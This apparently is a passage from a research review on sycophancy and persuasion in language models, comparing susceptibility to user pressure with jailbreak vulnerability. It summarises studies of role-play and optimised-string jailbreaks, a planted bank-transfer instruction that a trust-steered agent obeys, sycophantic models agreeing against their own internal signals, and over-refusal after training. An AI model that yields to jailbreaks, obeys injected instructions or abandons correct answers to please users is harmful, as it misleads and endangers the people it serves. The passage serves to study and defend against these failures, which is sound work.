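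Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's confidence to filter out uncertain questions, but this may not have removed those that were hard for the other models. If Qwen 2.5-72B initially answered only 61% of the medical questions correctly, many of them were still difficult for it. The filter may also favour GPT-4o-mini, which comes from the same developer and may get similar questions right. This matters for the correlations because GPT-4o-mini ranks first in every domain.

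The filter probably makes the domains look more alike than they are, because it removed more of the uncertain questions from medicine and hate speech than from general facts. A better comparison would match questions across domains by each model's margin between "yes" and "no". If a model still flipped more often on medical questions than on others with the same margin, initial confidence could not explain the difference.

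#### Questions and messages

Huang and colleagues used yes/no questions in all three domains they tested, so format alone cannot explain why medicine had the lowest average. The content of the questions is a more likely explanation. PubMedQA questions are about the findings of particular studies, and the examples in the paper's appendix don't include the studies' abstracts. One example is whether an initial X-ray is necessary before a type of bladder examination in children. A model that has not learned the result of that study has to guess, and its guess may be correct but unstable.

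DuET-PD takes its health questions from the same exam as its other knowledge questions, which makes them useful to compare. Averaged over the models, the flip rate was 63% on health questions and 65% across all subjects. The low robustness on PubMedQA may therefore have more to do with questions about single studies than with medicine in general. Giving the models the abstracts would be a simple test of this.

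Yes/no answers can also be ambiguous in a dialogue. In one appendix example, GPT-4o-mini first says that a post approving of the alt-right is hateful. The user denies it, and the model's replies begin with "No" but then explain why the post could be hateful. The "No" may mean that the user is wrong. When the separate check also returns "No", the test counts a flip. If the earlier replies were still in the conversation, the model may have repeated their "No" without changing its judgement. This problem mainly affects questions whose correct answer is "yes", so it could distort a comparison between domains with different shares of such questions.

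The persuasive messages may also be weaker in some domains. In DuET-PD, GPT-4o-mini failed to argue for the intended answer in 2.8% of the safety appeals but only 0.3% of the knowledge appeals. The rate reached 12% for misleading safety appeals to negative emotion. Tan and colleagues replaced the failed appeals and edited fewer than 100 by hand, but even the appeals that passed may have been less convincing when they argued for something harmful. When GPT-4o-mini refused to choose the most plausible unsafe option, the researchers used the first one listed. Both problems would lower the flip rate on safety without making the models more robust.

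#### Safety training

Safety training could explain why all nine models in DuET-PD resisted persuasion better on safety questions. Huang and colleagues give the same explanation for the two models that held firm on hate speech. But Qwen 2.5-72B and Llama 3.3-70B have also had safety training, and their verdicts on hate speech were much easier to change than their answers about facts. If safety training is the explanation, it would have to work very differently in two sizes of the same Qwen model.

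Tan and colleagues found that five of their seven open models were easier to argue out of the safe option than into it, the reverse of what we would expect if safety training had taught them to prefer safe answers. Mistral 7B v0.3, for example, gave up 67% of its safe choices under misleading messages but corrected only 48% of its unsafe ones. GPT-4o was easier to move towards the safe option than away from it, but it corrected only 26% of its unsafe choices. Its strong resistance on safety therefore includes a reluctance to change its answer even when the change would make it safer.

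## Whether jailbreaks and persuasion exploit one weakness

Models that resist persuasion on one kind of question tend to resist it on others, but this correlation can't show whether the same thing goes wrong inside the model each time. Researchers have looked for a common cause by applying the same training methods to jailbreaks and persuasion, and by studying what happens inside models when they judge harm, refuse or give in to a user.

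### The argument for a common weakness

Irpan and colleagues argue that a model should respond to the content of a question and ignore irrelevant cues. Saying "I like answer A" before asking for a sum does not change the correct answer, and framing a request for bomb-making instructions as role-play does not make the instructions less dangerous. A model that gives in to either cue is being inconsistent, because it answers the sum correctly and refuses the request for instructions when the cue is absent.

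If this is right, developers can use the model's own response to the plain prompt as the training target for the prompt with the cue, instead of writing an ideal response to every attack. If they later change their rules about what to refuse, they can generate new targets from the updated model.

Irpan and colleagues accept that sycophancy and jailbreaking are different problems, even though both take the form of inconsistency. The two failures could have different causes inside the model.

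Peng and colleagues found that five persuasion tactics worked about equally well in their simulated consultations. They conclude from this that resistance to sycophancy is "a general property of model alignment", and suggest that developers could train models to reason from evidence under social pressure in general, rather than defend against each tactic separately.

Their statistical model offers some support, since differences between the doctor models accounted for about 64% of the variation not explained by tactics and requests. But the statistical model assumes that switching from one request to another changes every doctor model's odds of agreeing by the same factor, so it cannot show whether a model that resists one request also resists the others. The raw rates suggest that some models resist certain requests much more than others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to prescribe opioids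 in 12% of conversations and to order a CT scan in 68%.

### Relevant opinions, and two kinds of judgement

Before training a model to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt, someone has to decide which parts are irrelevant. A user's opinion can be relevant, such as a physician's view of a diagnosis. The text around a request can also matter, because asking for a scene in which police arrest a chemist is different from asking for the chemist's recipe.

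In the sycophancy data that Irpan and colleagues built, the user always prefers a wrong answer, so ignoring the user is always right. That would not be true in ordinary use. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and users wrongly dispute ten of those answers but rightly correct 15 of the other 20. A model that never changes its answers ends with 80 right, one that accepts every correction ends with 85, and one that accepts only the valid corrections ends with 95. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much.

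Refusing and answering also depend on different abilities. A model must have learned a date to keep its answer correct under pressure, whereas refusing a request about a nerve agent requires it to recognise that the information is dangerous. Knowing more chemistry does not make it more likely to refuse. Refusals also differ from one another. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety in six models and finds that, at every layer, the two kinds were less alike than their matched controls. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar division between refusals for safety and refusals of badly posed tasks.

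De Marez and colleagues separate a model's margin for the truth from the push of a message, and conclude that factual sycophancy is not "a single scalar property". This separation helps to locate the disagreement. One could define a similar margin between refusing and complying. The margin for a fact would depend mainly on knowledge and the margin for a refusal mainly on safety training, but the push could still be common to both.

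Suppose a claim of expertise shifts a model's log-odds by 3 toward the response the user is pushing for, whatever the subject. A model that favors refusing a harmful request by a margin of 5 would still refuse, but one that favors the correct medical answer by a margin of 2 would change its answer. Halving the shift would preserve the medical answer and make the refusal more secure, whereas more safety training would increase only the refusal's margin. Jailbreaks and persuasion would exploit one weakness to the extent that the shift is the same across domains, even though models change their responses at very different rates in different domains.

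### Training models to ignore the cue

Irpan and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to be consistent. Both start from pairs of prompts, a clean prompt and the same prompt with a user's opinion or a jailbreak added.

The output method, bias-augmented consistency training, trains what the model writes:

1. The original model responds to the clean prompt.
2. The researchers pair this response with the wrapped prompt.
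3. They fine-tune the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt, going through the data once.

Activation consistency training trains the model's internal states, called activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token in the prompt.

1. The researchers record the original model's activations on the clean prompt.
2. They run the model they are training on the wrapped prompt.
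3. They adjust its weights to bring the new activations closer to the recorded ones.

In the third step, training reduces the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h(clean)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, where h stands for the activations at one layer and token. Training on every token was unstable. This method never gives the model a response to imitate.

A preliminary test suggested that the activation method could work. When the researchers copied the clean activations directly into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

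They then trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, separately for sycophancy and jailbreaks. For sycophancy, they trained on questions from three reasoning and science datasets, with an added preference for a wrong answer, and tested the models on MMLU. For jailbreaks, they took harmful requests from HarmBench and disguised them with, for example, role-play or added text. They kept only the cases where the model refused the original request but complied with the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The jailbreak tests came from two other datasets, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, and included some types of attack that were not in the training data.

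The table shows the follow rate on MMLU and the attack success rate averaged over the two jailbreak tests. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Follow rate: untrained | Follow rate: activation method | Follow rate: output method | Attack success: untrained | Attack success: activation method | Attack success: output method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 46.8% | 19.4% | 9.5% |
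| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.7% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 57.8% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 19.9% | 20.5% | 66.0% | 47.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 13.3% | 10.8% | 57.5% | 38.1% | 5.7% |

The two methods scored within three points of each other on sycophancy for every model. The output method did better on jailbreaks every time, by more than 32 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

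The output method also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests than the activation method did. Before training, Gemini answered 93.8% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after activation training and 75.5% after output training. These rates come from only 191 prompts, and the uncertainty ranges for the two methods overlap slightly. Other settings of the output method gave smaller safety gains but fewer refusals of harmless requests, so part of the gap in attack success comes from the setting the researchers chose.

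### What the difference between the methods suggests

Bringing the activations back towards their clean state matched the output method on sycophancy but fell well behind it on jailbreaks. This suggests that the two failures have partly different mechanisms, because if one internal reaction to irrelevant cues caused both, the activation method should help about equally with both. For example, a user's opinion might mainly change how the model processes the question, while a jailbreak might act more as the model begins its response, which only the output method trains directly.

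The position of the added text could also explain the gap. In Irpan and colleagues' example of sycophancy, the opinion comes before the question, so the clean and wrapped prompts both end with the whole question. Some jailbreaks add text after the request, so the two prompts may have only the closing marker in common at the end. This leaves the activation method very little to train on, which Irpan and colleagues say makes it less effective. A fairer comparison would put opinions and jailbreak text in the same positions and check whether the gap remains.

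Irpan and colleagues also found that the two methods change a model differently. When they trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, the output method moved the activations further from their clean state, while the activation method barely changed the probability the model gave the target responses. This shows that the same failure can have more than one remedy, so even if different remedies worked for jailbreaks and persuasion, that would be weak evidence that the two exploit different weaknesses.

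Their DPO results are further evidence against a single weakness. They trained models to prefer the response to the clean prompt over the response to the wrapped one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut average attack success to 5.8%, almost the same as the output method. But the same procedure applied to sycophancy raised the follow rate from 14% to 27%. The two training sets were different, and DPO gave the best sycophancy result of any method on Gemma 2 2B, so the increase could be peculiar to one training run.

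A direct test would train a model to resist either jailbreaks or persuasion and then measure its resistance to the other, but no reported result comes from such a test. Irpan and colleagues tested some of the jailbreak-trained models on MMLU questions, and the output-trained Gemini scored 85.4%. Those questions contained no user opinions, so the score measures knowledge rather than resistance to persuasion.

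### Harm and refusal inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations to find out how it produces its behaviour. They often compute a direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. They test whether a direction affects behaviour by strengthening or weakening it while the model runs. They compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

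In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They found one direction representing whether a request is harmful and another representing whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

To check that the directions do different things, they gave the models harmless requests and told them to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if not. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the models' judgement, moving answers from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction mainly changed their tendency to refuse, and generally left "No" in place because a refusal might also begin with "No".

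Zhao and colleagues then used each model's activations to classify successful jailbreak prompts as harmful or harmless. The table shows how often the classification was "harmless".

| Model | Persuasion | Optimised string | Prompt template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.0% | 0% | 46.5% |

In the two Llama models, persuasion often changed the internal signal of harm, while most other successful jailbreaks left that signal in place and suppressed the refusal. A persuasive jailbreak therefore looks more like an attempt to argue a model out of a fact, where the user's argument changes the judgement the answer depends on. The difference also suggests that jailbreaks don't all exploit the same weakness, and so can't all share one with sycophancy.

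A simpler explanation for some of these cases is that the persuasive rewrite may have made the request less harmful. Zhao and colleagues also counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so some of the jailbreaks they recorded as successful may have produced nothing dangerous.

### Truth and agreement inside the model

Sycophantic models may also have an internal signal that the user is wrong. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) examined the attention heads of twelve open models. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. He ranked the heads twice, first by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

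Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging statements stayed at about 70%. Pandey concludes that these models register the error and agree anyway. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also stayed the same, at 50%, but this is weaker evidence because guessing would give the same score on true-or-false statements. In the largest models, silencing the heads was not a reliable test, probably because other components can perform the same function.

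In the five models Pandey tested, agreement on matters of opinion used many of the same attention heads as agreement with factual errors, but the directions for the two were nearly orthogonal. Resistance to persuasion on plain facts might therefore not extend to contested judgements about social bias.

Pandey's result resembles what Zhao and colleagues found for optimised strings. In both cases, the model has an internal signal that should lead to the right response, and something later overrides it. The signals are different, though, and neither study tested whether the same components override them. An experiment could test whether any components suppress both the signal of harm under a jailbreak and the signal of error under a user's false claim.

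Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, found that refusal and sycophancy were organised differently in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. After disrupting the components that supported refusal, they restored the activations along one direction only, which recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. For sycophancy, they compared runs in which the model was instructed to be sycophantic or not. Changing the activations along one direction removed only 29.7% of the difference between these runs, while changing the full set of activations at that layer removed 80.8%.

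Refusal in this model therefore depends on a narrow mechanism, while sycophancy is more distributed. The two tests are not equivalent, because one reverses damage the researchers caused and the other compares two sets of instructions. The sycophancy also came from an instruction rather than user pressure. But the contrast is consistent with *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes failed refusals as a shift towards generating procedures and sycophancy as a broader weakening of independent judgement.

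Sycophancy may not be a single mechanism either. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that excessive praise and agreement with false claims have largely separate directions. Sycophantic agreement and justified agreement have almost the same direction in early layers and separate only in later ones. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that flattery and group pressure act through different internal pathways. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no single direction that controlled whether the models gave in to pushback.

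Suppressing an activation direction thought to represent giving in is risky. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) finds that the direction it used for steering overlaps about equally with the activations for sycophantic agreement and for correct agreement, so weakening it could also make a model less willing to agree when the user is right.

### Changing sycophancy and trust

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, changed how sycophantic models were and measured the effect on refusal. In each of three Qwen3.5 models, they found an internal feature that was more active in sycophantic replies than in independent ones. They then fine-tuned the models on sycophantic replies while adding that feature artificially. Because the feature was already present, training built less of it into the weights, and the models were less sycophantic once the researchers removed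 the added feature.

In the largest model, this reduced sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same replies, but refusal of plainly stated harmful requests rose by only 2.1%, and in the smallest model refusal fell. Supplying randomly chosen features could improve refusal just as much, so the small gain may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

The result was different when the researchers added a fixed sentence urging the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic replies then made the models much less likely to refuse. Supplying the feature during training prevented part of this drop in refusals, and about 95% of it in the largest model.

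This pattern fits the idea that jailbreaks and persuasion push a model in the same way, but that the push needed to change its answer differs by task. Sycophancy had little to do with refusing a plain harmful request, but it mattered when a user pressed the model to comply. The evidence has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues report the recovery only for selected versions of the models. They also used harmful requests as one of the seven kinds of prompt for finding the feature, so the feature may partly represent harmful compliance rather than sycophancy in general.

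Jailbreaks and persuasion may also both exploit a model's trust in the user. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, define this trust as a model's willingness to act on a claim it cannot check, such as a credential or a step the user says they have completed. They built 2,000 conversations, each with one reply that relies on the user's claim and one that doesn't. Both replies help with the request, so distrust here does not mean refusal. They used these pairs to learn adjustments to six models' activations that made the models rely on such claims more or less.

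Lasnier and colleagues report that the adjustments also affected behaviour in safety tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). In one example, Qwen3.5-27B read a list of bank transactions that contained a planted instruction to transfer money. The model ignored the instruction and finished the user's task when trust was lowered, but made the transfer when trust was raised.

A user who falsely claims to be a physician and one who falsely claims to be doing authorised research both rely on the model accepting something it cannot check. If both claims work because the model trusts the user, making it less trusting should help it resist both, but should have little effect on how it responds to harmful requests that come with no claim.

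## Whether training in one domain protects the others

If the same weakness causes failures in several domains, training a model to resist pressure in one of them should also protect it in the others. Four studies have trained models to keep correct answers under pressure or to refuse requests that rest on a false premise. Two of them also tested the models on subjects outside the training data, and both found some benefit. Their main results do not cover jailbreaks, so they don't show whether training on facts or medicine also makes models harder to jailbreak.

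### What a test of transfer needs

Suppose researchers train a model to keep its correct answers about general facts and want to know whether this also protects its medical answers. They need at least three versions of the model: the original, one trained on facts and one trained on medicine. They then put the same medical questions and the same pressure to all three. If F₀, F(facts) and F(medicine) are the flip rates, the share of the achievable protection that transferred is

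T = [F₀ − F(facts)] / [F₀ − F(medicine)]

If the original model abandons 60% of its correct medical answers, the medicine-trained model 10% and the facts-trained model 35%, T is 25/50, or 0.5. A fourth model, trained on factual questions without any pressure, would show how much of the 25-point fall comes from fine-tuning in general. If that model abandoned 50% of its correct medical answers, fine-tuning in general would account for 10 of the 25 points.

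A flip rate can also fall without the model's judgement improving. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then switches to a wrong answer on 20 of those under pressure, a flip rate of 25%. If training makes it get the same 20 questions wrong from the start, the flip rate falls to zero, but the model still ends with 60 right answers. Researchers therefore have to report initial accuracy. They also have to measure receptiveness, because a model that never changes its answer has a flip rate of zero in every domain. For harmful requests, they would compare attack success rates and check for over-refusal.

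All four studies checked in some way whether training had damaged the model's knowledge. The table shows how they meet the other conditions.

| Study | Training data | Tested outside the training domain | Receptiveness measured | Over-refusal measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Facts, medicine and hate speech together | No | No | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Knowledge and safety together | No | Yes | No |
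| Xiao and colleagues | Medical questions | General facts | In medicine only | No |
| *When Helpfulness Backfires* | Requests about common drugs | Performers, writers and geography | No | On 20 valid requests |

### Training on three domains together

For each of their six models, Huang and colleagues collected 500 conversations in which the model had abandoned a right answer, drawn from all three domains and all the persuasion conditions. They used 400 for training and 100 for testing. The training taught the models to identify the persuasive tactic and keep the right answer. For comparison, the researchers also tested the untrained models with a system prompt that warned them to keep correct answers when they met persuasive arguments.

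Averaged over all domains and conditions, robustness after fine-tuning was 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 79.3% for Mistral 7B, but only 13.7% for Llama 3.3-70B and 11.5% for Llama 3.2-3B. The table shows robustness by domain in the baseline condition. Each cell lists the values for the untrained model, with the warning, and after fine-tuning, in that order.

| Model | BoolQ (facts) | PubMedQA (medicine) | Latent Hatred (social bias) |
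|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% / 88.6% / 98.5% | 40.4% / 81.6% / 95.7% | 83.9% / 95.2% / 99.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 71.5% / 75.8% / 58.3% | 28.2% / 70.0% / 59.0% | 21.0% / 50.7% / 87.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.6% / 65.8% / 61.8% | 33.6% / 53.4% / 79.0% | 54.5% / 65.2% / 99.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 34.1% / 43.2% / 34.7% | 21.9% / 29.7% / 23.1% | 50.0% / 43.6% / 65.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 35.1% / 58.1% / 35.1% | 3.7% / 40.7% / 6.7% | 0.7% / 11.8% / 0.7% |
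| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5% / 31.3% / 11.3% | 4.3% / 22.4% / 4.6% | 5.7% / 10.0% / 17.6% |

This experiment cannot show that training in one domain protects the others, because every model was trained on examples from all three. Even with that training, the benefit can be very uneven. Fine-tuning made Mistral almost impossible to persuade on hate speech and more than doubled its robustness on medical questions, but barely helped on factual ones. Qwen 2.5-7B improved only on hate speech. If the training had taught these models to resist persuasion in general, their factual answers should have become more stable too.

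Differences of a few points mean little here because each domain has only 30 or 40 test questions. Qwen 2.5-72B's apparent drop on factual questions is also unreliable. Its scores without training seem to come from the main experiment on all the questions, recalculated with a different denominator, while its other scores probably come from the smaller test set.

Some of the published averages don't match these detailed results. Huang and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised Mistral's robustness from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the detailed results for the untrained model average about 49%, so the gain is closer to 30 points than 44. They also report that the warning worked slightly better than fine-tuning for Qwen 2.5-7B (41.8% against 41.4%), but the detailed results with the warning average 35.8%, which would make fine-tuning the better method.

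The warning clearly did better than fine-tuning for both Llama models. It raised Llama 3.3-70B's robustness on medicine from 4% to 41%, while fine-tuning raised it only to 7%. The warning improved robustness in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Because the warning mentions no particular subject, this shows that one general instruction can make a model more stable in several domains. However, the researchers tested it only on questions the model had answered correctly, where keeping the answer was always right.

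Fine-tuning did not protect some models when the reply format changed. After training, Mistral kept 79.0% of its correct medical answers, but only 22.8% when it also had to give a confidence score. Qwen 2.5-7B's robustness on hate speech was 65.0% without the score and 0.8% with it. Llama 3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern on hate speech, with 17.6% without the score and 72.5% with it. The pool of training examples included both formats, but the two tests may have used different questions.

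The fine-tuned models also made some new errors before any persuasion. Huang and colleagues chose questions that each model originally answered correctly. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini still got 94.2% of them right, or 87.0% when it gave confidence scores. For Mistral, the figures were 91.9% and 79.1%. Robustness counts only the answers that were still right just before persuasion, so it leaves out these errors.

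GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% result is hard to interpret because every training example rewarded the model for rejecting the user's claim, and the researchers never tested whether it would still accept a valid correction. The model may have become better at recognising false arguments, or it may just have stopped changing its answers.

### Resist-only and balanced training

Tan and colleagues measured both possibilities on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it with DPO on pairs of replies. The worse reply in each pair came from the model's own conversations in their test, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the better one.

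Tan and colleagues built their resist-only data from conversations in which a user argued against a right answer. Each misleading message gave two preference pairs. One favoured a refutation over the model's original reply, and the other favoured the right answer when the question came up again. The balanced data, which they call "Holistic", added similar pairs from conversations in which the user corrected a wrong answer, and these favoured accepting the correction. Both datasets also favoured right answers given before any pressure.

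The resist-only set had 25,610 pairs and the balanced set had 48,332. Both used the same 650 knowledge questions and 474 safety questions. The table shows the results on new questions from the same two sources, after three persuasive messages. It includes the results of prompting the model to consider evidence carefully, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information.

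| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: right at first | Knowledge: flip rate | Knowledge: receptiveness | Safety: right at first | Safety: flip rate | Safety: receptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 72.0% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 37.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 72.0% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist-only training | 36.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 90.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
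| Balanced training | 37.5% | 73.5% | 89.4% | 89.0% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Resist-only training almost eliminated flips in both domains, but it also largely stopped the model from accepting corrections. On safety questions, the model abandoned 0.7% of its right answers and corrected 1.2% of its wrong ones, so it responded to good and bad arguments in nearly the same way.

Balanced training cut the flip rate on safety questions from 94% to 14% while the model still accepted 70% of corrections. The flip rate on knowledge questions fell only from 97% to 74%. Both domains were in the training data, so even training on a domain does not guarantee much protection there.

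One possible explanation is that the model saw mostly misleading users in the safety examples and mostly helpful ones in the knowledge examples. Examples of resisting came only from questions the model first answered correctly, and examples of accepting a correction came only from questions it first answered wrongly. If its initial accuracy was the same on the training questions as on the test questions, the balanced data taught it to resist on about 341 safety questions and accept corrections on about 133. For knowledge, it learned to resist on about 243 questions and accept corrections on about 407.

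This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was almost the same when Tan and colleagues trained the model on a fifth of the resist-only data, which contained no examples of accepting corrections. That model's flip rate was 14% on safety and 72% on knowledge.

Training may have helped more on safety because the model learned to recognise the safe option. Its initial accuracy on safety questions rose from 72% to about 90%, while its accuracy on knowledge questions hardly changed. A model that can identify the safe option can tell whether a user is arguing for it or against it. On knowledge questions, the model was still wrong more than 60% of the time, so it would have been less able to tell whether a user was arguing for the correct answer.

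Better safety accuracy could also come from excessive caution, since a model that always chose the most cautious answer would do well on these questions. Tan and colleagues did not test models on harmless questions that look dangerous, which would show whether training had increased over-refusal.

The smaller resist-only set also raises doubts about how much the corrective examples contributed. With only 5,404 pairs, it produced nearly the same balance between flip rate and receptiveness as the full balanced set of 48,332. On knowledge, the small set gave a flip rate of 72.1% and receptiveness of 92.3%, compared with 73.5% and 89.4% for the full set. On safety, it gave a flip rate of 13.6% and receptiveness of 64.8%, compared with 14.0% and 70.3%. The full set did give higher initial accuracy on safety, 89.0% compared with 84.1%.

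The difference appears with longer training. Doubling the resist-only data reduced receptiveness on safety from 65% to 10%, while receptiveness never fell below 70% with the balanced sets. Stopping training at the right moment is therefore less important with balanced data.

### When resistance is worth the cost

How much resistance a model should have depends on how often its users are wrong. On the safety questions, the balanced model ends with 96.7% right if users correct all its mistakes, and 76.5% right if users instead attack all its right answers. The resist-only model ends with 90.2% and 89.4%. If a share m of users are misleading and the rest are corrective, the expected accuracy is

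balanced: 96.7 − 20.2m

resist-only: 90.2 − 0.7m

Balanced training gives better results than resist-only training when m, the share of users who are misleading, is below about one-third, and worse results when m is higher. On knowledge questions, the formulas are 93.4 − 83.5m for balanced training and 45.6 − 11.5m for resist-only training, so balanced training is better until about two-thirds of users are misleading.

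These calculations weight all errors equally. A company might accept some stubbornness on weapons questions but want a model for medical staff to accept corrections. The same training could then be suitable for one product and harmful in another, even if resistance transferred perfectly between them.

### Training on medical pressure

Xiao and colleagues tried a prompt and fine-tuning on Med-Stress, their test of clinical pressure. The prompt casts the model as an assertive expert and tells it to put evidence above authority. It applies from the first message, before any sign that the user will push back.

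The prompt helped stronger models far more than weak ones. GPT-4o kept 92.8% of its right answers with the prompt, up from 41.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 kept 96.6%, up from 62.7%. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 1.6% to 8.0%. GPT-4o evidently had the knowledge to defend its answers but needed an instruction to do so.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's replies to medical questions outside the test set, including conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 kept the right answer under pressure. GPT-4o checked the replies, and experts reviewed a fifth of them. After training, Llama kept 99.8% of its right answers through three messages, and Qwen's flip rate fell from 19.6% to 0.1%.

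Better medical reasoning alone was not enough to produce this result; Llama needed examples of staying firm. In a control experiment, the researchers trained it only on DeepSeek-R1's correct first answers, leaving the later pressure out of the training examples. Llama then kept 6.4% of its right answers, compared with 1.6% before training.

The trained model also kept 99.75% of its right answers when GPT-4o reworded the pressure messages or translated them into other languages for 200 questions. This shows that its resistance transfers to new wordings, but the messages used the same four kinds of pressure as in training, so the result doesn't test whether it transfers to new kinds.

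Xiao and colleagues also tested whether models would accept corrections backed by valid clinical evidence. They compared their method with Tan and colleagues' balanced training and with persuasion-balanced training. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal introduced persuasion-balanced training in 2025 to teach models both to resist and to accept persuasion. The first two columns are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the third appears to be for the same model.

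| Training method | Right before pressure | Of these, kept | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' balanced training | 74.4% | 11.2% | 98.0% |
| Persuasion-balanced training | 74.5% | 61.4% | 78.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning | 76.9% | 99.8% | 59.7% |

The methods that made the model more resistant to pressure also made it harder to correct. After Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning, the model rejected about 40% of valid corrections. On a test of 800 questions, that would be roughly 75 rejected corrections, compared with about one right answer abandoned under pressure. Rejecting a valid correction is more serious than ignoring a bare assertion, because the user has supplied real evidence.

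Xiao and colleagues combine firmness and receptiveness in an overall score, on which their method reaches 90%, compared with 68% and 36% for the others. About three-quarters of the questions test whether the model keeps a right answer, so the score gives more weight to firmness. If both counted equally, their method would still lead, with about 80% against 70% and 55%. The comparison does not include the untrained model's receptiveness, so it is unclear how much of that receptiveness the training removed.

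### From medicine to general facts

Xiao and colleagues then tested the medically trained model on the factual questions that Xu and colleagues had used in *The Earth is Flat because*. Of all the experiments in the four studies, this one comes closest to the transfer test described above, because the model was trained on medical data and tested on non-medical questions. The table shows the share of right answers that the model kept.

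| Question set | Untrained | Role-based prompt | Medical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, first set | 25% | 32% | 63% |
| Natural Questions, second set | 40% | 50% | 72% |
| TruthfulQA | 50% | 72% | 86% |
| BoolQ | 37% | 55% | 69% |

Medical training also partly protected the model on general facts. It removed more than 99% of the flips on medical questions, 72% on TruthfulQA, and about half on three other factual question sets. The model still lost between 14% and 37% of its correct factual answers.

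Xiao and colleagues did not train a version on general facts, so T cannot be calculated exactly. It has a lower bound, however, because even perfect factual training could not reduce the flip rate below zero. T is at least (75 − 37) / 75, or 0.51, for the first set and at least 0.72 for TruthfulQA, so at least half of the achievable protection seems to have transferred.

Some of this benefit may come from fine-tuning in general. On MMLU, the trained model's accuracy rose from 55% to 70% in high-school mathematics and from 56% to 71% in philosophy, but stayed about the same in computer security and world religions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model learned structured reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which could also help it defend a fact. Comparing it with the control model, which trained without pressure, would help test this, but they report the control's results only for medicine.

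The benefit could also come from a general tendency to keep the same answer. The researchers did not test whether the trained model accepts valid corrections outside medicine. If it rejects 40% of them there, as it does in medicine, this tendency has transferred along with its resistance to persuasion.

The model's activations are consistent with this concern. Xiao and colleagues compared the trained and untrained versions of Llama on cases where only the trained one kept its answer. In the first 12 layers, training had shifted the activations in much the same direction whatever the input. They interpret this as a general change of stance that occurs before the model processes the details of a case. Such a change could help with any subject, but it could also make the model resist before it has processed the evidence. All the inputs were medical, so the analysis does not show whether the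 same shift occurs on general facts.

### From drug names to writers and places

*When Helpfulness Backfires* trained models to comply less with illogical requests. The researchers asked models to write a letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. This was illogical because both names referred to the same drug. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 complied in all 50 cases, although earlier tests had shown that they could match the names almost perfectly.

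The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3-8B on 300 such requests, each paired with a refusal that a larger model had written after receiving hints. They tested both on cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and Llama's from 30 to 99. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79 cases and Llama in 70.

The models also received requests about performers, writers and places that have two names. A request that treats a writer and their pseudonym as different people, for example, has the same flaw. The paper reports similar improvements in these subjects, so training on drugs transferred beyond medicine.

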